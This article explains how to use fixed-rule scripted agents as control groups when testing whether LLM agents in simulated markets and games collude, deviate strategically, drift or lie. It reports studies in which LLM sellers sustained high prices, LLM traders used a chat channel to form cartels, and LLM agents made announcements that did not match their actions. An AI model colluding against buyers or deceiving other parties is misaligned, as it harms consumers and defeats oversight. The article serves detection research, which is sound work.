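# Scripted agents as control groups for detecting misbehaviour in AI agents

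## Scripted agents, learned agents and the logic of a control group

A scripted agent is a computer program that follows fixed rules and does not learn from experience. Economists have used scripted agents in simulated markets since around 1990, at first to study how markets work. When run in the same environment as AI agents, they can also serve as a control group. They show what happens there when no agent learns or plans, and so how much of an outcome could be due to the AI agents. The practice has no settled name, and its methods come from several fields, including experimental economics, market surveillance and research on pricing algorithms.

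In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, set prices in simulated markets with two competing sellers. They instructed each model to maximise long-run profit, said nothing that hinted at collusion, and gave the sellers no way to exchange messages. Prices still rose quickly and settled well above the competitive level. High prices alone do not show whether the models' behaviour was responsible or whether the rules of the market would have led almost any seller to charge similar prices.

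In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave the same LLM agents the same private values, costs and profit instructions, and changed only the rules of exchange. The agents realised 56.4 per cent of the possible gains from trade when buyers and sellers were paired at random to bargain, and 88.6 per cent in a call market, which collects sealed offers and matches them all at once. Anyone who saw only one of these markets could easily have attributed to the models a result that owed much to the rules.

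Prices may also be high because agents fail to find the competitive price. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) drew this conclusion in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* after LLM traders converged on equilibrium more slowly than human traders, or not at all. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had made a similar point about an older kind of pricing program in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They cited an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs held back output and so raised prices. Some of those programs could not have sustained a collusive bargain, because they had no memory of past moves and no concern for future profit, yet they held back even more output than the others.

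### Scripted and learned agents

A scripted agent may use randomness and react to what it sees. A seller that always charges one cent less than its cheapest rival charged in the previous round is scripted, because the rule that links observation to action never changes. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training. Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation and revises an entry after every move. An LLM agent is a learned agent that chooses its actions by calling a large language model.

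LLM agents do not fit neatly into either category. Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters it uses to compute its output, and in most market experiments the weights then stay fixed. The agent's behaviour can still change, because the model responds to its context, the text it receives at each call, and that text changes from round to round. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gave each LLM seller a table of the last 20 rounds, along with a short plan and a short "insight" that the seller had written the round before. Sellers running Google's Gemini changed their price in half of rounds 2 to 30 and in only 8 per cent of later rounds, although their weights stayed the same.

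An experimenter can write down a script's rule in advance and check every action against it, but an LLM agent can write itself a new rule of thumb during the experiment and carry it forward in its notes. This is the useful difference between them, rather than memory, because a script can also base its actions on history.

### Control groups, baselines and probes

A control group differs from the group being studied only in the factor under test, so that an observer can attribute a difference in outcome to that factor. Here the factor is whether a script or a trained model makes the decisions. Everything else has to match: costs and values, the number of participants, their available actions, what they can observe, the order and number of moves, and how the experimenter scores the result. Chupilkin's experiment instead varied the rules and kept the agents and payoffs fixed.

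Information is probably the easiest item on that list to get wrong. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market for a single asset, with LLM traders, a market maker and "noise traders", which are scripts that buy or sell random quantities averaging zero. As LLM traders replaced noise traders, the market price followed the asset's underlying value more closely. This is a real finding about the market, but the noise traders ignored the underlying value, while the LLM traders acted on the gap between value and price. The improvement therefore combines the effect of using that information at all with the effect of using it as a language model does. A third group of traders, scripted to buy below the underlying value and sell above it, would separate the two effects.

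A baseline is any result that an experimenter uses for comparison, whether or not it meets the conditions of a control group. The noise traders in that market provide a baseline, and so do human results from an earlier laboratory experiment and prices computed from theory.

A probe is a scripted agent with a different purpose. The experimenter chooses its behaviour to draw a revealing response from a learned agent. For instance, a scripted seller might cut its price once, in round 50, and then return to the old level. The probe is part of the learned agent's environment, and its own profit is of little interest.

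A replay agent is a script that repeats the actions a learned agent took in another run, so it cannot respond to its current partners. A run is one complete, independent play of the environment. It is usually the unit of statistical analysis because rounds within a run depend heavily on one another. When scripts and models share a run, assigning one participant to a script rather than a model also changes the outcomes of the others, which is called interference.

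### Random traders in the double auction

The founding experiment for this kind of comparison used a double auction, a market in which buyers post bids and sellers post asks. In the continuous form, a trade takes place as soon as a bid meets an ask, and the New York Stock Exchange runs on a variant of it. Each buyer has a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2018) defines allocative efficiency as the traders' total profit as a percentage of the profit available at the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. If a seller with a cost of 30 sells her only unit to a buyer who values it at 70, when another buyer values it at 100, the trade yields a profit of 40 out of a possible 70, an efficiency of 57 per cent.

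The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that small groups of people trading under these rules come close to the equilibrium price, though none of them knows it. Most economists attributed this to the traders' pursuit of profit. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recounts how he came to doubt that explanation. After the stock market crash of 1987, which press reports blamed on program trading, he taught a course in which students wrote trading programs, and they asked him to enter one of his own. He and Dan Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. Twelve copies of this program extracted about 99 per cent of the available surplus, about as much as human traders did. The two men assumed that a software bug had caused this result and spent months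 looking for it.

They published the result as Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. A zero-intelligence trader is a scripted trader that quotes random prices. The constrained version never quotes a price at which it would lose money, while the unconstrained version quotes any price in the permitted range. Gode and Sunder ran both versions and human traders through five markets with different supply and demand. Niu and Parsons reproduce the mean efficiencies, in per cent:

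| Market | Random, unconstrained | Random, constrained | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Market 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Market 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Market 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Market 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

Average efficiency over the five markets was 78.3% for unconstrained traders, 98.7% for constrained traders and 97.6% for humans. The unconstrained and constrained traders differed only in the ban on losses, which raised efficiency by about 20 points on average and by 49 in the fourth market. Everything that people add to random offers, including memory, greed and strategy, did not raise average efficiency, and in the fifth market the humans did worse than the constrained traders. Gode and Sunder inferred that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the motives or intelligence of the traders.

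The mechanism is statistical. A buyer with a high value draws bids from a wider range, so on average it bids more and tends to trade early. Sellers with low costs ask for less on average and also tend to trade early, so the best-matched traders leave first. Gode and Sunder later examined which market rules produced the efficiency, and Sunder reports the worst cases for random traders. If a market allocated goods at random, efficiency could fall to zero. Making offers binding and giving priority to the better price raises this minimum to 75 per cent. Letting both buyers and sellers make offers, rather than buyers alone, raises it to 81 per cent.

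Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reviewed the research that followed and explained that modelling traders without strategy shows what the market mechanism does by itself, which lets researchers work out what trader behaviour adds. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, applied the idea outside the laboratory by testing a model of random order placement against data from the London Stock Exchange.

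### Objections to the inference

The 1993 paper's findings about prices have held up less well. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among random traders can lie far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that probability theory alone can predict the size of the gap. On this view, the random traders had seemed to find the right price partly because Gode and Sunder's markets suited them.

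Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, went further and denied that the prices converge at all. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for simulated constrained random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for a simple program that estimates from past offers how likely its own offer is to succeed, so a little learning was enough to reduce the variation almost to the human level.

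Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes on its traders. Gjerstad and Shachat also object that no market does this. An exchange can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it has no information about what the good is worth to her and no reason to collect it. Refusing to trade at a loss is a minimal form of rationality on the trader's part. If so, the 20-point gap between unconstrained and constrained traders measures the effect of trader behaviour, and the experiment shows that behaviour matters a good deal, though very little rationality is needed.

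The market's rules also pose a problem. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication in which the original results depended crucially on a detail of the trading protocol that earlier readers had overlooked.

The efficiency figures still stand, but the critics changed the interpretation of what they isolate, and the same lesson applies directly to LLM agents. Chupilkin's prompts told the models not to bid above value or ask below cost, so a constrained random trader would be a fair match for them. In the market that Struski and colleagues built, the models were free to make losing trades, so the constraint would keep the script from trades that the models had to avoid on their own. The right control also depends on the outcome being measured, since a random trader can be an excellent control for efficiency but a poor one for price stability.

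### The pricing game and the collusion index

Much of the research on collusion among AI agents uses a different environment, a repeated pricing game. Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning programs in it, Fish and colleagues put LLM agents into the same game, and Lee extended the LLM version from two sellers to four. Each seller offers one product that costs 1 to make, and in every round all of them set prices at the same moment. With Lee's parameters, the quantity that seller i sells is

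qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)),

where the sum runs over all four sellers. The 2 stands for product quality, the 0.25 sets how readily buyers switch between products, and the 1 in the denominator stands for buyers who walk away. Profit is (pᵢ − 1) times qᵢ. The sellers see past prices but never this formula.

The game has two benchmark prices. The competitive price is the one-period Nash equilibrium, where no seller gains by changing its price alone. With four sellers it is 1.33, and each earns 0.0815 per round. The joint-monopoly price, which a single owner of all four firms would choose, is 2.05, and each firm then earns 0.2011. To hold that price, sellers must forgo the gain from undercutting each other. If one drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, its profit rises to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08.

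The collusion index places average profit on the scale between these two points:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

For four firms the denominator is 0.2011 − 0.0815 = 0.1196. If the firms average 0.15 per round, the index is 0.0685 / 0.1196, or 0.57, so they have captured 57 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring.

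The index measures profit, so it can mislead about prices. If all four firms charge 3.00, far more than a monopolist would, most buyers walk away, each firm earns about 0.034, and the index is −0.40. If all four charge 1.14, which is below the competitive price, the profit and the index are about the same. Lee met this problem in practice and therefore reports prices alongside the index. In markets of four identical sellers, each running the cheapest version of a company's models, the index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT sellers' mean price was 2.62, so their negative index did not reflect hard competition.

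A high index also does not establish collusion in the economist's usual sense. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing defection. Fish and colleagues also include cases where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to. Scripted sellers are relevant to both definitions. Lee's markets contained only language models, so they show that the choice of model matters but not how a simple rule would have scored. Every Claude seller opened at 2.50. Prices in the all-Claude markets became fixed within 10 to 15 rounds. After round 30, across all markets that included Claude, its sellers responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 18 per cent of the time. A few lines of code could open at 2.50, follow rivals' price cuts for a while and then stop. If such scripts also scored near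 0.79, there would be much less reason to attribute the score to anything the model had worked out.

### Coordination, strategic deviation and drift

"Misbehaviour" in a group of AI agents covers at least three things, which can occur separately. A comparison that detects one may miss the others.

Coordination means that agents' actions depend on one another in a way that serves a shared goal, with or without messages. Four sellers who ignore one another and all happen to charge 2.05 are not coordinating, no matter how high their index is. To detect coordination, an experimenter needs one group whose members can respond to one another and a second group, in the same market, whose members cannot. Replay agents can serve as the second group.

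Strategic deviation is a departure from assigned or permitted conduct that responds to incentives or to other agents' behaviour. For example, a pricing agent told to stay below a price cap is deviating strategically if it breaks the cap only when its rivals have already raised their prices, but is merely unreliable if it does so occasionally and at random. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to keep the learned agent, run it against scripted rivals that differ in a single respect, and compare what it does. A market made up entirely of scripts would help little, because the learned agent would be missing.

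Drift is change over time in how an agent acts in situations that are otherwise alike, and it is hard to establish that the situations are alike. In Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers answered a new undercut with a price cut 51 per cent of the time in rounds 2 to 30, and 22 per cent of the time later. This could be drift, or the agents may have been responding in a constant way to a changed situation. By the later rounds, most markets without GPT sellers had settled, and the table of recent prices each seller saw looked quite different. Testing for drift means presenting the same situation at two different times. It also helps to keep scripted agents running throughout. Their rules are fixed, so any lasting shift in their results beyond chance must come from the environment or from the agents around them.

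## Choosing and writing the scripts

Each script implements one simple explanation of what the LLM agents did. For example, LLM sellers might earn near-monopoly profits just by adding a fixed mark-up to their cost every round. If scripted sellers that do this also earn near-monopoly profits, such profits are not evidence that the LLM sellers did anything cleverer. If the scripted sellers earn much less, a fixed mark-up alone doesn't explain the LLM sellers' profits, and the experimenter can try a slightly more complex script.

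### A ladder of scripts

The scripts below run roughly from the crudest to the most elaborate. Most of them work in both double auctions and pricing games.

| Script | What it does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | Picks any permitted price with equal chance | The market's rules produce the outcome, whatever the traders do |
| Random action without losses | Picks any price at which it cannot lose money | The rules and a refusal to lose money are enough |
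| Truthful bidding | Quotes its exact value or cost | Honest quotes are enough |
| Fixed margin | Keeps the same distance from its value or cost | A rule of thumb is enough, with no attention to rivals |
| Fixed monopoly price | Always charges the joint-monopoly price | Prices are high, but nobody is responding to anybody |
| Undercutting | Charges slightly less than the cheapest rival did | Sellers are competing, but slowly |
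| Tit-for-tat | Opens high, then copies its rival's last move | Plain copying keeps prices up |
| Deliberate collusion | Holds the monopoly price, punishes any cut, then returns | None: it checks whether the detector works |

Random scripts suit questions about efficiency. Gode and Sunder's random no-loss traders captured almost all the available gains, so LLM traders that do the same have shown no particular skill. But *Fools Rush In* (2019) notes that such random traders fall short of human efficiency in asymmetric markets, for instance when every seller has the same cost. Human-level efficiency in such a market would need an explanation beyond random trading.

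The simplest rules can be hard to beat. Cliff (2021), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, describes a trader whose strategy is set by one number between −1 and 1. At 0, it bids at random but never at a loss. At one end of the range it quotes its limit price, and at the other it tries to beat the best existing quote by the smallest possible amount. Cliff cites trials in which the two strategies at the ends of the range, neither of which learns, sometimes outperformed well-known adaptive ones.

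In the four-seller pricing game, cost is 1, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If all four sellers add 30 per cent to their cost, the collusion index is −0.06. At 50 per cent it is 0.33, and at 100 per cent it is 0.99. Sellers that charge double their cost, ignoring demand and one another, would therefore score higher than the all-Claude markets in Lee's experiment, which averaged 0.79. This is partly because the game's parameters put the monopoly price close to twice the cost. A script with one arbitrary margin proves little, so it is better to run a range of margins and report which of them reproduce the LLM result.

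The step size in an undercutting script needs similar care. Four sellers that open at 2.50 and undercut one another by one cent a round need 117 further rounds to reach the competitive price. If the experiment stops after 50 rounds, they will look like a cartel. The result of tit-for-tat depends just as heavily on the opening price. Four sellers that copy the cheapest rival's last price will stay at the price they start with, which gives an index of 0.42 at 2.50 and 1.00 at 2.05.

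The collusive script is a positive control. The experimenter knows that the misconduct is present, so a detector that misses it is useless. The script works best alongside the fixed monopoly price script, because both charge 2.05 as long as nobody deviates, and only the collusive one reacts to a price cut. A detector that flags both is measuring the price level, not coordination. A detector that flags only the collusive script may still be picking up some peculiarity of that script. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found this problem in detectors that read a language model's internal activity. These detectors mostly responded to the instruction to collude, whether or not the agent followed it.

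### Matching the script to the LLM agent

Giving scripted and AI agents the same interface removes many accidental differences between them. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market with LLM traders and rule-based traders, and described the rule-based traders as benchmarks and control conditions. All traders submit orders through a standard interface, and the software checks that buyers have the cash and sellers have the shares. The LLM traders followed their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. The natural control for a model told to act as a value investor is therefore a value-investing script rather than one that maximises profit.

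The script should have access to the same information as the LLM about past rounds and the length of the game. If an LLM seller sees the last 20 rounds, the script should see no more than that. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the models were told how many rounds there would be. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round 9 of ten-round cooperation games and never in round 10. Tit-for-tat does not count rounds, so it could not have done this. A script that cooperates until the last round and then defects would be a closer match.

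A script is harder to match to an AI agent when the agent reads text. The simulated stock market in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) has a rule-based baseline of 1,000 retail traders, who use numbers such as financial indicators and past returns and do not interpret news or forum posts. The baseline also runs in a separate simulator. Any difference from the LLM market could therefore come from the news, the software or the language model. Running the main simulator with its news signals set to zero would at least have removed the difference in software.

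The actions available to a script and a language model can differ even when the rules look identical, because language models sometimes produce replies that the software cannot read. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) had pairs of LLM agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a reply was still unreadable after one retry, the software recorded a defection, so a formatting error looked like a deliberate defection. A script makes no formatting errors, so the experimenter can either exclude these moves or make the script defect at random equally often.

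Some experiments use a script as a fallback for the model. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026), a fixed policy supplies the move whenever the model's answer is missing, invalid or late. If the log doesn't mark these moves, the experimenter will be comparing scripts with agents that are partly scripted.

A script can answer almost instantly while an LLM may need several seconds, so in a continuous market the script would get to every good offer first. Lopez-Lira's market runs in discrete rounds for this reason and shuffles the order of submissions within each round.

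Budgets of money, stock and offers are easy to equalise between scripts and LLMs, but computation is not. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) compared seven LLMs with three scripted players in a card game of auctions and bargaining. The scripts never bid more money than they had, while the worst LLM did in 1.2 per cent of auctions. This may reflect poor judgement, but Müller and Müller point out that the scripts received structured data and did exact arithmetic, whereas the LLMs had to extract the figures from text and keep track of them.

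In the same game, about 75 per cent of DeepSeek v3.2's bids came when no rival had bid since its own last bid, which looks like a mistake. The scripts did the same in 59 to 67 per cent of their bids. An auction in this game ends only when all bidders pass in the same round, which probably explains much of the pattern. It does not explain all of it, since some LLMs rarely bid against themselves.

The experimenter cannot remove every difference between the model and the script. A language model has knowledge of economics from its training, and it has to interpret an instruction such as "maximise profit", a step that a fixed rule does not have. Rewording the prompt can change the model's behaviour but not the script's. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the model, its prompt and its memory, and the experimenter should report it that way.

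### Random, theoretical and fitted rules

Drawing rules at random guards against choosing, perhaps unintentionally, the script that gives the desired answer. With Cliff's trader, an experimenter could draw a strategy number for every participant, run several hundred markets and see where the LLM market's prices fall in the distribution. If a third of the random populations reach the same prices, the LLM result is unremarkable. But many random rules are silly, so beating them may mean very little. Cliff also describes a version of the trader that tries different strategy numbers and keeps the most profitable one. That version is no longer a script, because it learns.

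Rules from theory come with a predicted outcome, which makes errors in the code easier to find, but the theory often relies on information that the agents lack. For example, to write a script that charges the monopoly price of 2.05, the experimenter has to calculate that price from a demand formula that the LLM sellers never see. This makes the script a good reference point but a poor match for the sellers. A script that adds a fixed margin to cost requires no hidden information.

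Fitting a rule to past behaviour gives the most realistic script, but it also carries the greatest risk of building the misconduct into the baseline. Suppose four LLM sellers have settled on a price of 2.05 and an experimenter fits a pricing rule to their records. The script will also charge about 2.05, so comparing it with the sellers will show no difference and their misconduct will go undetected. A replay agent, which repeats recorded actions exactly, is the extreme case of this problem, though it is useful in tests for coordination.

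The remedy is to fit the rule to behaviour that is not under suspicion. The data could come from human sellers, from a period before the LLM agents arrived, or from the same model in one-round markets, where nobody can reward or punish anyone later. Even then, a fitted script is probably best used alongside scripts from theory, because it is hard to be sure that old data are free of misbehaviour.

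### BAZAAR

The benchmark *BAZAAR* (lechmazur, July 2025) is close to a public version of such a ladder. It ranks 26 LLM entries together with 29 algorithmic strategies in a double auction. Each game has four buyers and four sellers, lasts 30 rounds and allows no messages. Every trader has a private value. In each round, all eight submit sealed quotes, and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. Trades take place at the midpoint between the two quotes, and all quotes then become public.

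Raw profits would depend heavily on luck, because some traders draw better values than others. The benchmark therefore compares each trader's profit with what truthful bidders earn under the same conditions, meaning the same round number, distribution of values and spread. In effect,

score = (trader's profit − average truthful profit) / standard deviation of truthful profit,

with limits at −5 and 5. A score of 0.369 is thus a little over a third of a standard deviation above truthful bidding. These are some of the average scores from 2025:

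| Trader | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM | 0.394 |
| o3 | LLM | 0.369 |
| Enhanced Bayesian | Updates its beliefs about prices | 0.105 |
| Momentum | Fixed rule: follows the price trend | 0.097 |
| Shading +5 | Fixed margin | 0.013 |
| Truthful | Quotes its exact value | −0.036 |
| Collusive | Collusive strategy | −0.041 |
| Q-learning | Learns from its own profits | −0.049 |
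| Penny Jumper | Improves on the best quote by one step | −0.148 |
| GPT-4o mini | LLM | −0.176 |
| Random | Random without losses | −0.546 |

OpenAI's o3 came first in the benchmark's skill rating, which depends on how traders place against one another, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had the higher average. Scripts that quote honestly, add a small fixed margin or follow trends all earned much less than these two models, so none of these strategies fully explains the models' earnings. Language models in general did not do this well, and 13 of the 26 LLM entries scored below the truthful bidder. All of these models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

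The random bidder's score is low because its bid is often too far from its value to produce a trade, and each trader has only one quote per round. This is consistent with the high efficiency of whole markets of no-loss random traders, since efficiency measures all traders' combined gains rather than one trader's profit.

*BAZAAR* provides good baselines but not a control group. Its score does not adjust for who the other seven traders are, though they can affect it greatly. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) points out that one adaptive trader can do very well among random traders and much less well among more sophisticated ones. To remove this effect, the experimenters ran 100 trials for every possible ratio of trader types. The same problem affects the "Collusive" entry, because a single colluder has nobody to collude with. Its ordinary score therefore does not show whether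 a detector would catch a group.

Several of the baselines, including Q-learning and the benchmark's Roth-Erev and bandit strategies, are learned agents, not scripted controls. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a Q-learner also updates itself by a fixed rule. But a program that adjusts to its own profits may reach high prices by itself, so it cannot show what happens without learning.

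The choice of script can change how far LLM agents appear to overprice. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compared electricity markets of LLM agents with markets of random bidders and of a simple learning program, which mostly repeats the price that has paid best so far. The equilibrium price was 15 cents. Prices among the LLM agents climbed from about 14 to 18 cents, while those among the learning programs settled at about 16.5. The LLM agents' final price was therefore about 3 cents above equilibrium, but using the learning program as the control would halve the apparent excess to about 1.5 cents.

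*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a follow-up to *BAZAAR*, gave the traders a chat channel. It reports that all the tested models used the channel to form cartels. The messages are striking evidence, but the experiment had no scripted traders, and it used six participants instead of eight and eight rounds instead of 30. It therefore cannot show how far prices or profits would have moved without the chat.

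### Similar scores, different conduct

Two groups can earn the same amount in quite different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in each game, and could keep any increase in the value of their chips as a bonus.

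The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of LLM agents and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent tracks the values the other players might hold. It proposes the swap with the highest expected gain, and after each acceptance or refusal it discards the values that are inconsistent with that response. It is closer to a script than a Q-learner is, because its decision rule stays fixed while its beliefs change.

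In the version with three colours, the results were as follows:

| | Humans | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible total gain | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| Chips offered per chip requested, accepted swaps | 1.04 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Proposer's average gain, accepted swaps | $1.21 | $0.44 | $0.33 | $3.17 |

The total gains of humans and GPT-4o were statistically indistinguishable, but people tended to swap chips one for one, while GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it asked for, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. GPT-4o often committed its chips early and then could not take a better offer. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and tolerated frequent refusals. Qian and colleagues observe that a test based on total gains alone could have led someone to treat GPT-4o as a substitute for a human negotiator.

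*BLAST* (2026), a simulated market for radio spectrum, is a rougher example. In one setting with second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, its LLM agents made 103 trades and a simple script made 25. It reports much closer efficiencies for this type of auction, at 71 per cent for the LLMs and 75 per cent for the script.

Agents that misbehave could also get an ordinary score. Sellers might take turns winning, or one agent might break a rule that brings it little profit. The experimenter therefore has to compare behaviour as well as scores, using the same measures for scripts and LLM agents. In a pricing game, these could include the opening price, how often each seller changes its price, and how it responds when a rival cuts its price. The experimenter should choose these measures before seeing the results, because with enough of them some difference is likely to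 turn up by chance.

### Specifying a script

A script's name is not enough to identify it. In *BAZAAR*, the strategy called "Random" never bids at a loss, while "ZIC Pure", named after a random trader that never takes a loss, is described as choosing its price deterministically. Published code outlines can also be misleading. The outline for Qian and colleagues' Bayesian agent continues until no profitable swap remains, but the game allows only nine proposals, so someone working from the outline alone could program a different agent.

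A usable specification states the rules, the inputs, the exact version, a calibration run and the output to expect from it. The calibration run tests the script without any LLM agents, and it has to fix the mix of other traders. It can also borrow a method that Lopez-Lira used on LLM traders, which is to vary one input, such as the ratio of price to underlying value, while holding everything else constant. An undercutting seller in the four-seller pricing game might have this specification:

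| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rules | Charge 2.50 in round 1. After that, charge 0.05 less than the lowest price any rival charged in the previous round, but never less than 1.05. |
| Inputs | Rivals' prices in the previous round. No demand formula, profits or earlier history. |
| Version | File name, date and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. No random seed, because the rule uses no randomness. |
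| Calibration run | A: four copies for 40 rounds. B: one copy for 10 rounds against three sellers that always charge 2.05. |
| Expected output | A: the price falls by 0.05 a round, passes 2.05 in round 10 and stays at 1.05 from round 30, with a collusion index of −0.58. B: the script charges 2.00 from round 2 and earns 0.224 a round. |

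## Placing the scripted agents and planning the runs

Scripts can fill every seat in an environment, some seats or only one. The choice changes what the experiment measures about the LLM agents and how many runs it needs.

| Design | Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | Runs with only LLM agents against runs with only scripts | The effect of replacing the whole population |
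| Mixed groups | Runs in which scripts fill a varying share of the seats | How the outcome and the LLM agents' behaviour change with the mix |
| Replacement | One run against the same run with a script in one LLM agent's seat | The effect of that one agent when the others are LLM agents |

### Separate runs

When scripted agents and LLM agents play in separate runs, neither can affect the other's results. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, with a game about a shared resource. Twenty agents, each linked to about five neighbours, play for up to 40 steps. Agents own blocks that represent polluting industry, green industry and military force. In each step, an agent can build more blocks and attack one neighbour. If the attacker has the larger force, it takes part of that neighbour's industry. Polluting industry uses up a common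 stock called the biosphere, and so does any military force that green industry does not offset. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Bhandary and colleagues led the LLM agents to believe, falsely, that green industry could restore the biosphere.

The LLM agents ran on GPT-5 mini, and the experimenters could switch four features on or off: a view of the neighbours' blocks, public announcements of the next attack, explicit permission to lie in them, and a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. Seven fixed numbers determined what each scripted agent built, and three more determined whom it attacked and how often. Bhandary and colleagues drew these numbers at random and gave all 20 agents in a run the same ones, so each run showed what happens when every agent follows the same rule.

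For each LLM experiment, they then picked the 1 per cent of scripted runs that most closely matched its resource levels over time and its rate of attacks. These runs clustered around particular levels of aggression, risk-taking and opportunism. Fixed rules could therefore reproduce some of the overall results of the LLM populations, but they did not capture how the LLM agents' behaviour changed when the experimenters switched announcements, permission to lie or the other features on and off.

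The match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the best 1 per cent of a large random sample will resemble almost anything the game can produce. A stricter test would be to select the rules using half of the LLM runs and measure how well those rules predict the other half.

The scripts also made no announcements, so they provide no control for the study's main finding, about lying. Without permission to lie, 44 per cent of the LLM agents' announcements did not match what they did in the next step, and with permission the figure was 65 per cent. But if a script announced its preferred target and then attacked with a fixed probability of 0.6, at least 40 per cent of its announcements would count as lies, although it has no intention to deceive. The 44 per cent alone is therefore hard to interpret. The increase to 65 per cent is more convincing, since a script whose behaviour does not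 depend on the permission would show no increase.

In the exploratory stage, Bhandary and colleagues combined the four features with six sizes of biosphere, which gave 96 settings, and ran each setting once. Pooling the runs still allows some comparisons. The 48 runs in which agents could see their neighbours' blocks kept 22.6 per cent of the biosphere on average, against 3.5 per cent in the other 48. But a comparison between two individual settings rests on one run of each, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is chance. Some of the settings were effectively repeats, because permission to lie and a record of honesty have no effect when agents make no announcements. The spread among those runs could have given a rough estimate of the noise.

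The noise between runs can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Those rates are averages over 500 tasks, which reduces the noise. A run of a market or a resource game is a single play in which early accidents affect what follows, so its results probably vary a good deal more.

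All-LLM runs have another limitation when every agent is a copy of the same model. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had groups of six play a game in which each player starts with 40 units and pays 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, all players lose their remaining units with a known probability. The group does best by paying nothing when that probability is below one half, and by paying exactly 120 when it is above. In groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents, 99.7 per cent of players paid 2 in every round, whatever the risk. When the risk is high, a script that always pays 2 and an agent that works out the best plan leave identical records. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the risk, as Huynh and colleagues did, or the agent's partners.

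### Mixed groups

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) provides terms for describing changes in an agent's partners. It divides the players in each test into a focal population, the agents under evaluation, and a background population, which the evaluators supply. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority and must cope with a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and must fit in with the others' habits.

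Melting Pot mostly used background players trained by reinforcement learning to behave in particular ways, rather than scripts. Simple code sometimes chained these behaviours together. In a game about keeping a river clean, for example, one player cleaned only when others were cleaning. A script that acted at random also took the focal seats among the same background players, and its score often set the bottom of the scoring scale. This crude control was informative because, in the cooking games, no trained agent beat the random script, even when playing with its own training partners. In some games, agents trained to maximise the group's reward did well in all-focal runs but scored close to random in mixed groups with players who exploited them.

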